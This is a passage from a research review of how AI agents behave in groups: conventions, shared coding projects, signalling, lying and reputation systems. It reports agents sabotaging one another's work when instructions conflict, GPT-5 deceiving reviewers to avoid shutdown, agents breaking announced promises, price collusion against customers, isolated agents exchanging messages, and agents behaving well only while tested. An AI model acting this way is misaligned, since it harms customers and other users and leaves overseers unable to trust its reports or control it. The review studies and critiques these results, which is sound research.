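Bin Tareaf's replication also used ten names and groups of 24. Ten of the twelve models formed conventions. For seven of them, Bin Tareaf could estimate a tipping point, the size of minority needed to overturn the convention. The human range is given as 21% to 25%. Two models tipped at 20%, which is hardly different, since one agent is about 4% of the group. The other five needed 30% or more. In another two models, even a minority of 40% failed to overturn the convention.

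### Are the models repeating a textbook result?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the agents' training data may have included descriptions of this kind of experiment. They showed 14 models the game's rules and asked what the rules resembled. Most models recognised a coordination game and said that players should repeat whatever had worked. Fewer could predict that everyone would converge. They also object that the program makes agents keep only the matched word after a success, which makes repetition trivial.

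Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that agreement within pairs doesn't guarantee agreement across a group. If twelve pairs each settle on a letter and every agent sticks to it, agents from pairs that chose different letters will keep mismatching. When asked, all the models they tested responded that they were playing against one opponent, so following textbook advice to stick with a successful letter would have hindered agreement across the group. Such advice also doesn't explain why a group would settle on M rather than Q, or abandon a convention that works.

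The reply is convincing about collective bias, but less so about why the agents converge at all, since a model could pick up a habit of matching its partner from human text without recalling a particular experiment. In Bin Tareaf's study, whether a model could name an experiment didn't predict its behaviour, which weakens Barrie and Törnberg's test too. Bin Tareaf also ran a version of the naming game that rewarded mismatches, and reports that this did not reverse the finding that conventions form. Bin Tareaf treats this as a sign of robustness, but it is also evidence against the incentive explanation, because agents playing for points should have stopped agreeing.

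The replication shows that an experimenter can easily mistake the effect of a shared starting point for a social process. At first, all agents saw the ten names in the same order, and in five models they matched on the first name in each of the first twenty interactions, so they had nothing to negotiate. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own random order, these models took 75 to 129 interactions to converge instead of 50, the fewest at which the test could detect a convention. Small changes in presentation could also prevent conventions. Phi-3 formed one in 90% of runs when a sentence described the agent's persona, but in none when a table gave the same information.

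None of these studies used a frontier model from 2026, and each group consisted of copies of one model. Mixed groups could behave differently, because models vary in which letters they favour.

### Working on a shared project

Agreeing on a letter is much easier than dividing up work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes swarms of Claude agents that had twelve hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they shared a forum and a code repository. One version of the prompt told the agents to form teams, another specified the teams, such as programming or play testing, and a third appointed one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

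Anthropic found that the choice of prompt made little difference. The games were bad in every version, with confusing interfaces and a pace too fast for people. This is only weak evidence that hierarchy doesn't help, because a chief executive could improve coordination without making the game any good. Anthropic's published figures on coordination average the three prompts together, so they don't show whether hierarchy improved it.

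The models themselves differed more. Anthropic tracked how many proposed code changes the agents merged into the shared version, and how much they worked on one another's files. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but both merged few of them because the changes often conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but mainly by staying out of one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their work. A high merge rate can therefore mean that agents have learned either to cooperate or to avoid each other.

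A shared forum may help more when the work divides easily. Anthropic set 45 agents to search 15 open-source projects for security flaws and review one another's findings. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), or about ten per million tokens. Agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million, or about three per million. But the separate agents had instructions to search only the core code, and about half of the group's findings were outside it. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable when counting only flaws in the core code. The group did develop a division of labour, with agents specialising in particular kinds of flaw and building their own tools.

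Agents may also communicate when nobody intended them to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on a shared board.

### When instructions conflict

Anthropic also told three instances of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. Instances of every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began sabotaging the others' work. Many later apologised, removed the sabotage and asked a person to decide. Of 120 runs with Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

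In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents invented a contest to see which version of the program performed best. The losers accepted the result even though it meant giving up the task their user had set, so a norm of fair competition seems to have overridden the assigned goal. However, in one case the agent that proposed the contest had looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour its own language. Human text is full of apologies, truces and contests, so imitation may explain the form these settlements took, but it doesn't explain why some models reached them much more often than others.

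### Acting alike and giving in to others

Copies of one model tend to make the same choice when they face the same situation, so some of the similarity in Anthropic's groups arose without agents influencing each other. When 30 agents started work at the same moment, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". An observer could mistake either pattern for a shared convention.

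Agents can gain or lose by behaving alike. In a pricing game, three to eight agents sold goods they had all obtained at the same cost, and each was supposed to maximise its own profit. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and still matched prices to the penny without one by watching a public list. This convention benefits the sellers at their customers' expense, as the incentive explanation predicts. But in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where agents could talk, they all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's score.

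Conformity in the stricter sense means giving up a view because others disagree. This is sensible in the naming game, where the goal is to match. It becomes a fault when the majority is wrong and the dissenter has better evidence. Anthropic tested this by giving groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four favoured the worse option, but other facts, each known to only one agent, favoured the better one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

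Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Human groups have the same weakness, because discussion tends to centre on what everyone already knows.

The low scores may have causes other than peer pressure. An agent may never have mentioned its private fact, or may have mentioned it and been ignored. A cleaner test would give one agent all the facts and group it with three scripted peers that back the wrong option. If the agent chooses correctly when alone but votes with the peers in the group, they have changed its vote. Varying the number of peers, and whether they give reasons, would show whether the agent responds to arguments or to being outnumbered.

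## Can AI agents believe one another's signals?

In Spence's job-market example, a level e of education costs able applicants e/2 and less able ones e, and any required level between 1 and 2 separates the two groups. If a study aid halved the cost for the less able, education would cost everyone e/2, and no required level would strictly separate the groups. Both would gain by meeting a requirement below 2, and neither would gain by meeting one above 2.

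The aid ruins the signal by narrowing the gap between the two groups' costs, not by lowering costs. If it cut everyone's costs by 90%, a bar between 10 and 20 would work just as well as one between 1 and 2 did before. If it cut only the less able applicants' cost, and only to 0.6e, bars between 1.67 and 2 would still separate the groups, but the lowest workable bar would rise from 1 to 1.67, and an able applicant's cost of meeting it from 0.5 to 0.83. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, finds the same effect in a model where companies sell AI writing help to applicants. Easier imitation forces able applicants to produce more to stand out, and the extra work can outweigh what the AI saves them, even when employers still learn exactly who is able.

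### What happened to written job applications

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examines a similar case in a human market, using data on about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short digital tasks. The data run from January 2021 to July 2024, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and of the site's own AI writing tool in April 2023. The researchers used a language model to score about 1.6 million of the applications from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely they addressed the particular job. They also measured how long applicants took to apply after opening a job post.

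Before ChatGPT, raising an application's tailoring score by one standard deviation helped applicants as much as cutting their bid by about $26, on jobs with bids of $30 to $250. Applicants who spent longer wrote more closely tailored applications, and those with higher scores were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating if hired. Tailoring was therefore a signal of effort, which employers could not see.

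Applications written with the site's tool averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for all applications before ChatGPT. Among those written with the tool, the ones that took longer scored lower. Scores across all applications varied more than before, but in the data from after March 2024 they no longer predicted a five-star result, although time spent still did. Employers' response to each extra point fell by almost two thirds.

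Galdin and Silbert conclude that employers no longer demand the signal, but they estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in it was still worth about as much to employers as $15 off the price. Other things also changed over those years, including applications per job, which more than doubled.

To isolate the effect on hiring, the researchers estimated a model of the market from the earlier data and simulated it with written signals removed entirely. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and wages fell by 5%. These changes were not observed on the site itself. Ratings didn't make up for the lost information. The researchers estimated that everything else employers could see about a worker, including reputation on the site, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. However, they inferred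 ability from workers' bids and the effort workers put into applying.

AI agents that pitch for work from other agents begin with the problem this market developed. An agent can produce a polished, tailored proposal in seconds whether or not it can do the job, so the proposal gives other agents little reason to believe it unless false claims are penalized.

### How much should a biased adviser reveal?

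Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts how much cheap talk can reveal when two sides' interests partly coincide. Suppose an adviser knows a used car's quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and a buyer makes an offer on the same scale. The buyer wants the offer to equal the quality, while the adviser wants it to be b higher.

If b is 0.12, the adviser can credibly distinguish only two bands, "low" for quality up to 0.26 and "high" for anything above. The buyer offers the midpoint of the band, 0.13 or 0.63. For a car of exactly 0.26, the adviser would like an offer of 0.38, which is halfway between the two offers, so it has no reason to prefer either claim. It prefers to say "low" for a worse car and "high" for a better one. Three bands are impossible, because the same reasoning requires each band to be 4b wider than the one below it. At b = 0.12, the second band would be at least 0.48 wide and the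 third at least 0.96, which together exceed the whole scale.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Amiri-Margavi and colleagues, 2026) gave this task to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B, and collected 12,000 messages. It measured how much a message revealed on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (the value to within a twentieth of the range).

| Adviser's bias b | Most bands possible in theory | Information revealed, theory | Information revealed, models |
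|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.78 |

The models revealed less as the conflict of interest grew, as the theory predicts, but always far more than the predicted maximum. They typically reported the true value plus their bias rather than giving vaguer reports. With b = 0.08, for example, they reported a car of quality 0.50 as roughly 0.56.

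This exaggeration is ideal against a buyer who takes the report literally, since the buyer then offers what the adviser wants. A buyer who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the true quality. The adviser would then gain by adding 2b, the buyer would subtract 2b, and so on. In theory, this escalation rules out exact reports, but the models stopped after the first step. They also behaved almost identically when told to maximise their own payoff and when told that honesty was important. This suggests that imitation or habits from training explain their behaviour better than incentives do. In laboratory versions of the game, people also reveal more than the theory predicts.

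Hasani Balyani and colleagues describe the payoffs as rewarding vagueness, but their own figures show that vagueness is the adviser's best option only when it cannot commit to accuracy. At b = 0.12, the adviser's average loss is 0.014 if it reveals everything and the buyer believes it, compared with 0.050 with two bands.

The buyer in this experiment was a statistical formula fitted to messages paired with their true values. An AI agent meeting an unfamiliar adviser has no such data and may not know the adviser's bias. Llama also failed 14 of 15 comprehension questions about the game, although excluding Llama changes the results little.

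### When lying pays

In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) tested eight older models in Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each pick A or B. One player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, so their interests are directly opposed. The model chose first, then wrote a message to the other player, who chose last. The researchers counted a message as a lie if it named the option the model had not picked.

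Llama 3 70B lied in 71 of 144 runs, Claude Opus in 32, GPT-4 Turbo in 23 and GPT-3.5 Turbo in none. In another version, which differed only in the order of play, the other player had already chosen, so lying could not help. Llama then lied 25 times, Claude Opus 5 times and the two GPT models never. Nobody had mentioned deception to the models. This is fairly good evidence that several of them lied more when it could help them win.

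The abstract adds that models with better reasoning tend to deceive more, but the evidence is weak. The researchers tested three correlations between scores on a mathematics benchmark and how much more a model lied when lying was useful, and only one was statistically significant. Across the seven models with comparable scores, the correlation between mathematical ability and lying in Matching Pennies is about 0.54, which could easily be chance with so few models.

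Newer models also break promises. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six games where players announce an action and then choose one privately. The models chose a different action from the one they had announced in 56.6% of scenarios, and most of their written reasoning showed no awareness of breaking a promise.

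That figure isn't an estimate of how often these agents would lie in practice, because the researchers wrote the announcements themselves and covered every possible combination, including many that no sensible group would make. In one game, a bar is enjoyable only if fewer than half the players go. If everyone has "announced" that they will go, it is sensible for a player to stay away instead. A model may also not treat a promise as its own if somebody else wrote it.

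A second experiment let the agents choose what to announce. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five agents play ten rounds of the same six games, using GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. Each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, saw what the others had announced, and then acted. Agents broke between 0% and 98.6% of their announcements, depending on the game and the model.

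Agents were honest most often when their interests coincided. In one game, everybody's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so misleading the others usually backfires. Claude agents kept their word all 1,000 times in this game, while GPT agents broke it 15.3% of the time. The game resembles the version of Farrell and Rabin's hiring example in which Sally gains nothing by lying about her ability.

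The share of broken announcements doesn't show how much harm they do, though. In another game, five diners split a bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive dish at the others' expense. GPT agents broke 96.7% of their announcements, mostly by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one, and earned 2.00 each. Llama agents broke 98.4%, but they mostly announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, and earned 2.99 each. Orders barely varied within either group, so an agent could have ignored its partners' announcements and predicted their orders from their past ones.

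Some agents became more honest with experience. Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round of the diners' game, 6% in the second, and 12% to 28% after that. Agents could see one another's past actions, so they may have kept their word to avoid losing trust, but no version of the game hid that history for comparison. In a game where one player must volunteer to give up some of its own payoff for everybody's benefit, GPT agents became less honest, breaking 10% of their announcements in the first round and more than 33% by the fifth.

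Shi and colleagues call most of the deception premeditated because, in the games where deception was most common, the agents' private plans usually already included announcing one action and taking another. But the researchers asked each agent to state its intended action and its planned announcement separately, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

Models in mixed groups were worse at understanding one another. Some treated announcements as commitments, while others treated them as non-binding. The resulting gaps in earnings appeared in the first round and were still there in the tenth. An agent therefore can't assume that a promise from another developer's model means what it would mean from a copy of itself.

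Agents may also lie out of habit, without gaining from it. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bidding for work deceived at a rate above 84% by default. When GPT-5 was explicitly permitted to deceive, it packed lies more densely into its bids, but this didn't help it win. Much of this could be imitation of human sales talk, which is full of exaggeration. Communication can still be useful when some agents lie. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) reports that agents sharing a resource managed it more sustainably when they could declare their intentions, even though some used the declarations to mislead their neighbours.

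### Do models lie more to other models?

Developers train models largely on conversations with people, so the models' honesty might not carry over to conversations between machines. An experiment posted on a forum in 2026 tested this with GPT-5, which played an AI team leader at an analytics firm. The leader had wrongly cleared a warning, and a review was under way into why a project had failed. Admitting the mistake could get the leader shut down, and the instructions made clear that nobody would check its report.

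GPT-5 deceived a human reviewer in 56% of runs and an AI reviewer in 94%. In another version, the reviewer was always an AI, but a director who took no part in the review had described the situation to the leader. GPT-5 deceived the reviewer in 58% of runs when the director was human and 90% when the director was an AI, with 50 runs each. The model seems to have responded to whether a person was behind the process, not to who would read the report. The chance of getting caught was the same in every version, so a simple calculation of risk doesn't explain the difference, but honesty towards people learned in training might.

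This result comes from one model in two similar scenarios, and another language model classified the answers. The experimenter also tried newer Claude and GPT models, but they recognised that they were being tested too often for the results to mean much. An older Claude model lied in at least 95% of runs whoever was listening, a rate too high to reveal any difference between listeners. So it remains unclear whether current models are less honest with one another than with people.

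### Does sounding like a machine help?

Agents may also respond to how a message is written. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito and colleagues (2025) asked language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to choose between two consumer products, academic papers or films based on short descriptions, one written by a person and the other by a language model. The models tended to choose the item described by a model, and did so more often than a small group of human raters.

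The models could be favouring their own kind, but they could also prefer the text without recognising its author. A model's training shapes both what it writes and what it judges to be well written, so text by a similar model should tend to score well. An experimenter could test this by keeping each text the same and swapping the author labels. A model's preferences should change with the labels only if it favours its own kind. In Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum games, most models offered more to people than to other AIs, which is evidence against a general loyalty to machines.

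Even if models did recognise one another by style, that would be a poor reason for trust. A seller can have a model rewrite a product description in a moment, as easily for a bad product as for a good one. Two copies of the same model can also work for operators with opposing interests. A buying agent that favoured the style would mainly reward sellers who had rewritten their descriptions, until every seller had done so.

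*LLM Semantic Signaling Game and Mechanism Design* (Zhu, 2026) models receivers who notice only some features of a message. A sender can then improve the features that the receiver checks and hide the deception in the rest. In the paper's simulations, phishing (fraud by messages that pretend to come from a trusted source) succeeded less often when receivers noticed more features. A buying agent could similarly reduce every description to a plain list of facts before comparing them, so that style doesn't affect the comparison.

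### What can still cost a machine something?

A forfeitable deposit can separate honest agents from cheats, which the effort put into a written message no longer does. Suppose an honest agent and a cheat would each gain 20 from winning a contract. An arbiter takes the deposit from 80% of cheats and, by mistake, from 5% of honest agents. With a deposit of D, a cheat expects to lose 0.8D and an honest agent 0.05D. Any deposit between 25 and 400 therefore makes the contract worthwhile only for the honest agent. With a deposit of 100, the honest agent gains 15 on average and the cheat loses 60.

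The money would usually be the operator's, so a deposit works whether or not the agent minds losing it. Honest participants lose little, as with the best animal signals. But if the arbiter punished honest agents as often as cheats, the deposit would be as uninformative as education that costs everyone e/2. Large deposits also shut out honest operators who can't afford them.

Spent computation is weaker evidence. Solving a puzzle that takes a cent's worth of computing power costs every sender the same, so it doesn't show which senders are more capable. It can still separate senders who gain different amounts from a message. If a genuine offer brings in 50 cents on average and a spam message brings in a tenth of a cent, a one-cent puzzle stops the spam and hardly affects the genuine offers. It won't stop a fraudster who expects to make $1,000 from one message.

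The receiver can also set a test. Spence's employer needed a signal only because it couldn't measure productivity before hiring, so a receiver that can measure it doesn't need one. Galdin and Silbert suggest that employers respond to AI-written applications with better screening or short trial hires. The "hard signal" in Vaccari's model is a supervised work trial.

Software is easier to test before hiring than a person is. Suppose a good agent gets 95% of tasks right, a mediocre one gets 80%, and a buyer gives each 50 tasks whose answers the buyer already knows. If the pass mark is 45, the good agent passes about 96% of the time and the mediocre one about 5%. Few job applicants would do 50 unpaid tasks for every employer, but an agent could do them in minutes, and several instances could share the work. The buyer has to choose new tasks each time, because an operator who knows them in advance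 can store the answers.

More testing doesn't always give the receiver more information, though. In Vaccari's model, when the minimum level of testing rises, a company selling AI help may switch from helping able applicants stand out to helping weaker ones blend in. Employers can then end up knowing less about applicants than before.

A test also has to involve the agent that will do the work. An operator could submit a strong model for the test and then use a cheaper one for the work, unless the buyer can verify the configuration or keeps mixing test tasks in with the real ones. A test of ability is weak evidence of honesty. A capable agent may still cheat when the stakes are higher, and one that recognises a test can behave well until it ends. A buyer worried about this can learn more from how the agent treated earlier customers, when it had no reason to think it was being tested.

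## Does a record of past behaviour make AI agents cooperate?

To test whether agents behave better when later partners will see their record, experimenters can give every agent a permanent name, keep an accurate record and show it to each new partner. This removes most of the problems that Hu and colleagues describe on open networks, but the results still conflict. In one large comparison, a visible record raised cooperation only modestly. In other experiments, agents that could gossip about one another cooperated most of the time.

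### Reputation compared with other mechanisms

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each model played four social dilemmas with instructions to maximise its own points.

- The prisoner's dilemma has the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.
- In the public goods game, three players each keep one point or put it into a pool. The pool grows by half and is split equally.
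- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2.
- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over more money while a partner decides whether to share the proceeds. Both get 10 if the investor invests and the partner shares. If the partner keeps everything, the partner gets 20 and the investor gets nothing. If neither cooperates, each gets 4.

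When the models played each game once, the newer ones nearly always defected. The researchers then added one of four mechanisms. Under repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 after each round and could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, each player got new partners every round and saw what those partners had done in their last three rounds. A fuller version also showed what those partners' earlier partners had done, and so on.

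The other two mechanisms rely on commitment. A mediator plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it and follows a rule that all players know, such as cooperating if both players delegate and defecting if only one does. A contract adds transfers of points between players. For example, anyone who defects might have to give the other player 2 points. The agents themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use.

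The scores below measure average earnings on a scale where 0 is what players earn if all defect and 1 is what they earn if all cooperate.

| Mechanism | All four games | Trust game | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Reputation, fuller histories | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
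| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 |

The size of these differences surprised Tewolde and colleagues, because they had proved that rational, selfish players can sustain full cooperation under each mechanism. But the theorem shows only that full cooperation is one possible equilibrium, and universal defection is another. The proof for reputation also assumes fuller histories that go back to the first round. For the three-round records used in the experiment, they prove a weaker result, which doesn't require that players would want to carry out the punishments they threaten.

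An agent has to guess less about other players' behaviour under a contract or mediator than under reputation. Under the example contract, defecting against a cooperator earns 3 − 2 = 1 instead of the 2 from cooperating, and cooperating with a defector earns 0 + 2 = 2 instead of the 1 from defecting. Cooperating therefore earns more whatever the other player does. Delegating to the example mediator never earns less than defecting. Under reputation, an agent gains from cooperating only if strangers in later rounds read its record and reward it. In a language model's analysis of the agents' written reasoning, uncertainty about other players appeared in 58% of decisions under reputation, more than under any other mechanism.

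### Why the record did so little

The incentives don't explain why reputation worked better in some games than in others. At a continuation probability of 0.8, a player can expect four more rounds. If every later partner would punish a defector, undercutting a partner who names 5 in the traveller's dilemma gains 1 point now and loses 3 in each later round, or 12 in total. Under the same assumption, a partner who keeps everything in the trust game gains 10 now and loses 6 per round, or 24 in total, if it stays in that role. Defectors therefore lose 12 times what they gain in the traveller's dilemma and only 2.4 times in the trust game, yet reputation helped most in the trust game and not at all in the traveller's dilemma.

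Part of this contrast comes from how the scores are calculated. In the trust game, the two players earn 20 between them whenever the investor invests, whether or not the partner shares. If both roles count equally, the score of 0.67 measures how often investors trusted their partners, not how often the partners shared. Partners probably shared some of the time, since investors who see a bad record have reason to stop investing, but a high average could hide a good deal of exploitation. In the traveller's dilemma, the average can instead hide one seller's cooperation. If one seller names 5 and the other names 2, they earn 2 on average, as if both had defected.

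The first round also affects later cooperation. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, models other than Gemini defected or undercut their partners 50% to 100% of the time before anyone had a record. In later rounds, the models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected. Members of a group that starts badly therefore get bad records, which give others a reason to defect against them.

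Cooperation based on records can collapse even when most players start by cooperating. Suppose 10% of players defect in the first round of the prisoner's dilemma, and afterwards everyone else defects only against partners with a defection on record. A player who punishes a defector then has a defection on its own record, so later partners punish it too. If partners change at random each round, the share of players with a defection on record rises from 10% to 19%, 34%, 57% and 81% over the next four rounds. If players kept the same partners, defection would be confined to the 19% of pairs that include a first-round defector, and the other pairs would keep cooperating.

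The models did no better with fuller histories, which should have solved this problem by showing whether a player defected against a cooperator or against a known defector. In the trust game, the models did clearly worse with them. In the prisoner's dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues tried five combinations of history length and continuation probability, and earnings across the five averaged about 1.44 points per round with either kind of record. So fuller histories weren't harmful in every game, but there is no sign that the models used them to distinguish punishment from cheating. This may be partly because the models had to read nested lists of coded moves, in which one partner's history contained the histories of several others.

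Tewolde and colleagues also report that, under reputation, models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. Partners have no history only in the first round, before anyone has been cheated, so the difference may reflect what happened in earlier rounds rather than how models respond to a good record. If a good record itself led to less cooperation than no record, agents would have little reason to build one.

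Another result contradicts the theory more directly. Cooperation through reputation should become easier as future rounds become more likely, but in the prisoner's dilemma with the simpler records, average earnings fell from 1.54 at a continuation probability of 0.7 to 1.41 at 0.8 and 1.32 at 0.9. The scoring method could partly explain this. The researchers ran a fixed number of rounds and weighted each in proportion to its chance of happening, so the first three rounds carry about two-thirds of the weight at 0.7 and at most about a third at 0.9. If cooperation declines over the rounds, average earnings will fall as the continuation probability rises, even if the agents behave identically. Comparing cooperation round by round would show whether they behaved differently.

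### What happens when better-earning models spread

The scores so far assume that all six models are equally common. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users gradually moved to the models that earned most. Without any mechanism, this selection lowered the average score from 0.07 to 0.02, because defectors earned more than the few cooperators. With repetition, the average score rose from 0.59 to 0.99, and with mediation or contracts it reached about 1.00.

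The simulation requires a table of what each model earns against each other model. The researchers left out reputation because they couldn't sensibly construct this table when partners change every round and their histories matter. The conclusion that selection strengthens cooperation therefore doesn't cover reputation, and the ranking of models gives no reason to assume that it extends that far. The two Gemini settings did well under the other mechanisms but earned the least under reputation, while Qwen3-30B, one of the weaker models elsewhere, earned the most.

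Selection also reduces the variety of models. In the repeated traveller's dilemma, only Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning matched the final population's average earnings in every run, so other models were disappearing from the population. Some of the improvement may come from similar models meeting each other more often. An open market where thousands of operators choose their own models might never become so uniform.

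The models' preference for repetition over reputation also differs from the result of a 2001 experiment by Dufwenberg and others, which Tewolde and colleagues cite. People in that experiment tended to give more when reciprocity was indirect than when it was direct. The comparison is loose, because the experiment tested whether people who had received help passed it on to someone else, whereas players in *CoopEval* had to judge a stranger by the stranger's record. People and models may be more alike in how they respond to fuller histories. In another human study from 2001, a simple rule based on a partner's past actions fitted people's behaviour better than a rule that also took the reasons for those actions into account.

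### When agents can gossip

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) got far more cooperation by letting agents describe one another's behaviour in words. Their main game is the standard one for indirect reciprocity, in which a donor can give up some of its own payoff to help a recipient, and no pair meets twice. In their system, ALIGN, the recipient then sends a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Before its next decision, each agent reads the accumulated gossip and reflects on how to maximise its own long-term payoff.

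The game had no announced end, and the researchers told agents to discount future payoffs by 1% per round.

| Model | Donations without gossip | Donations with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

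The average for the eight models rises from about 6% to 86%. The closest comparison in *CoopEval* is the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as mutual donation. Reputation reached 0.41 in that game.

The lower averages combine very different runs. Zhu and colleagues repeated each game five times, and the results for Qwen3-235B and Gemini varied so much that some groups must have cooperated almost fully while others hardly cooperated at all. Each agent also made only four donation decisions, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether cooperation would last.

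Some of the evidence fits the incentive explanation well. Without gossip, a donor gains nothing by donating, and the reasoning models never donated. When the game had a known last round, these models mostly refused to donate even with gossip, as backward induction predicts. They donated more when they had reason to value future payoffs more. But some chat models donated even when they couldn't gain from it, which looks more like a habit learned from human text or from training to be helpful.

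When the researchers added an agent that never donated and never gossiped, the others gave it less and less as negative reports accumulated. In another test, two agents never donated, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, honest agents still earned more than the pair, partly because they compared the gossip with their own experience. This is encouraging, but the pair followed a simple script, and their constant refusal to donate made them easy to identify. A cheat that behaved well most of the time would be harder to detect.

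When Zhu and colleagues replaced the gossip messages with a single 0 or 1, cooperation dropped sharply unless they also told the agents which digit was good. Even with that explanation, several models did worse than with full messages. In a written message, an agent can explain why an act was wrong and how others should respond, whereas agents who see only a digit or a list of moves have to work that out themselves.

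### When agents can choose their partners

In RepuNet, each agent is asked to keep track of its own reputation and to assess its partners. Each assessment has a description and a score from −1 to 1, and agents can pass it on as gossip. After an encounter, an agent decides whether to keep the other as a possible future partner. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* reports that cooperation collapsed without this system and survived with it in a prisoner's dilemma, a shared-resource problem and an investment game. Cooperative agents formed lasting clusters and cut off those that exploited others.

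Players in *CoopEval* had to interact with whomever they met, and they could punish a defector only by defecting too, which damaged their own record. A RepuNet agent can avoid this problem by ending the connection. Removing any one part of RepuNet reduced cooperation, so both the gossip and the choice of partners seem to contribute.

RepuNet's agents preferred to share good news about others, whereas the researchers say people prefer negative gossip. Training models to be agreeable could explain this. The preference would also make reputation less useful, since a newcomer needs to hear about cheats more than about honest agents. In ALIGN, however, reasoning models criticised defectors, while chat models mostly described them neutrally.

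Zhu and colleagues object that the RepuNet experiments included agents designed to be altruistic. If so, the reputation system may have preserved these agents' initial cooperation, which is easier than getting purely selfish agents to cooperate.

### Reading a reputation and caring about one's own

Reputation supports cooperation only if agents both treat partners with good records better and behave well to protect their own records. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested these two behaviours separately in five small open-weight models. Each trial was a single round of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The researchers gave the model a stranger's score, from −5 to 5, and a short matching history. They told it either that future opponents would see its choice or that the choice was anonymous.

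The three reasoning models cooperated with high-scoring strangers 53 percentage points more often than with low-scoring ones, and the two standard instruction-tuned models did so 37 points more often. Making the choice public raised cooperation much less, by about 12 points in the reasoning models and 4 in the others.

Models therefore respond to other agents' reputations more than they protect their own. Incentives don't easily explain why they respond to others' reputations. In an anonymous single round, defecting earns more against any stranger, so a model that only maximised points would ignore the stranger's score. However, rewarding people who have a good reputation is a common theme in human text. When their choice was private, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against strangers with a perfect score of 5 than against those with a 4. This hints at calculation, since the most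 trustworthy strangers may have looked easiest to exploit.

The models' weak concern for their own reputation could be reasonable. Cooperating adds 1 to a player's reputation score and defecting subtracts 1, a difference of 2. If the 53-percentage-point difference in cooperation is spread evenly over the scale, a score higher by 2 makes a later partner about 11 percentage points more likely to cooperate. The model would gain 0.3 to 0.4 points per later encounter from this, but it gives up 1 or 2 points now by cooperating. It would need roughly two to six later encounters to make up the loss, and the trial ended after one round.

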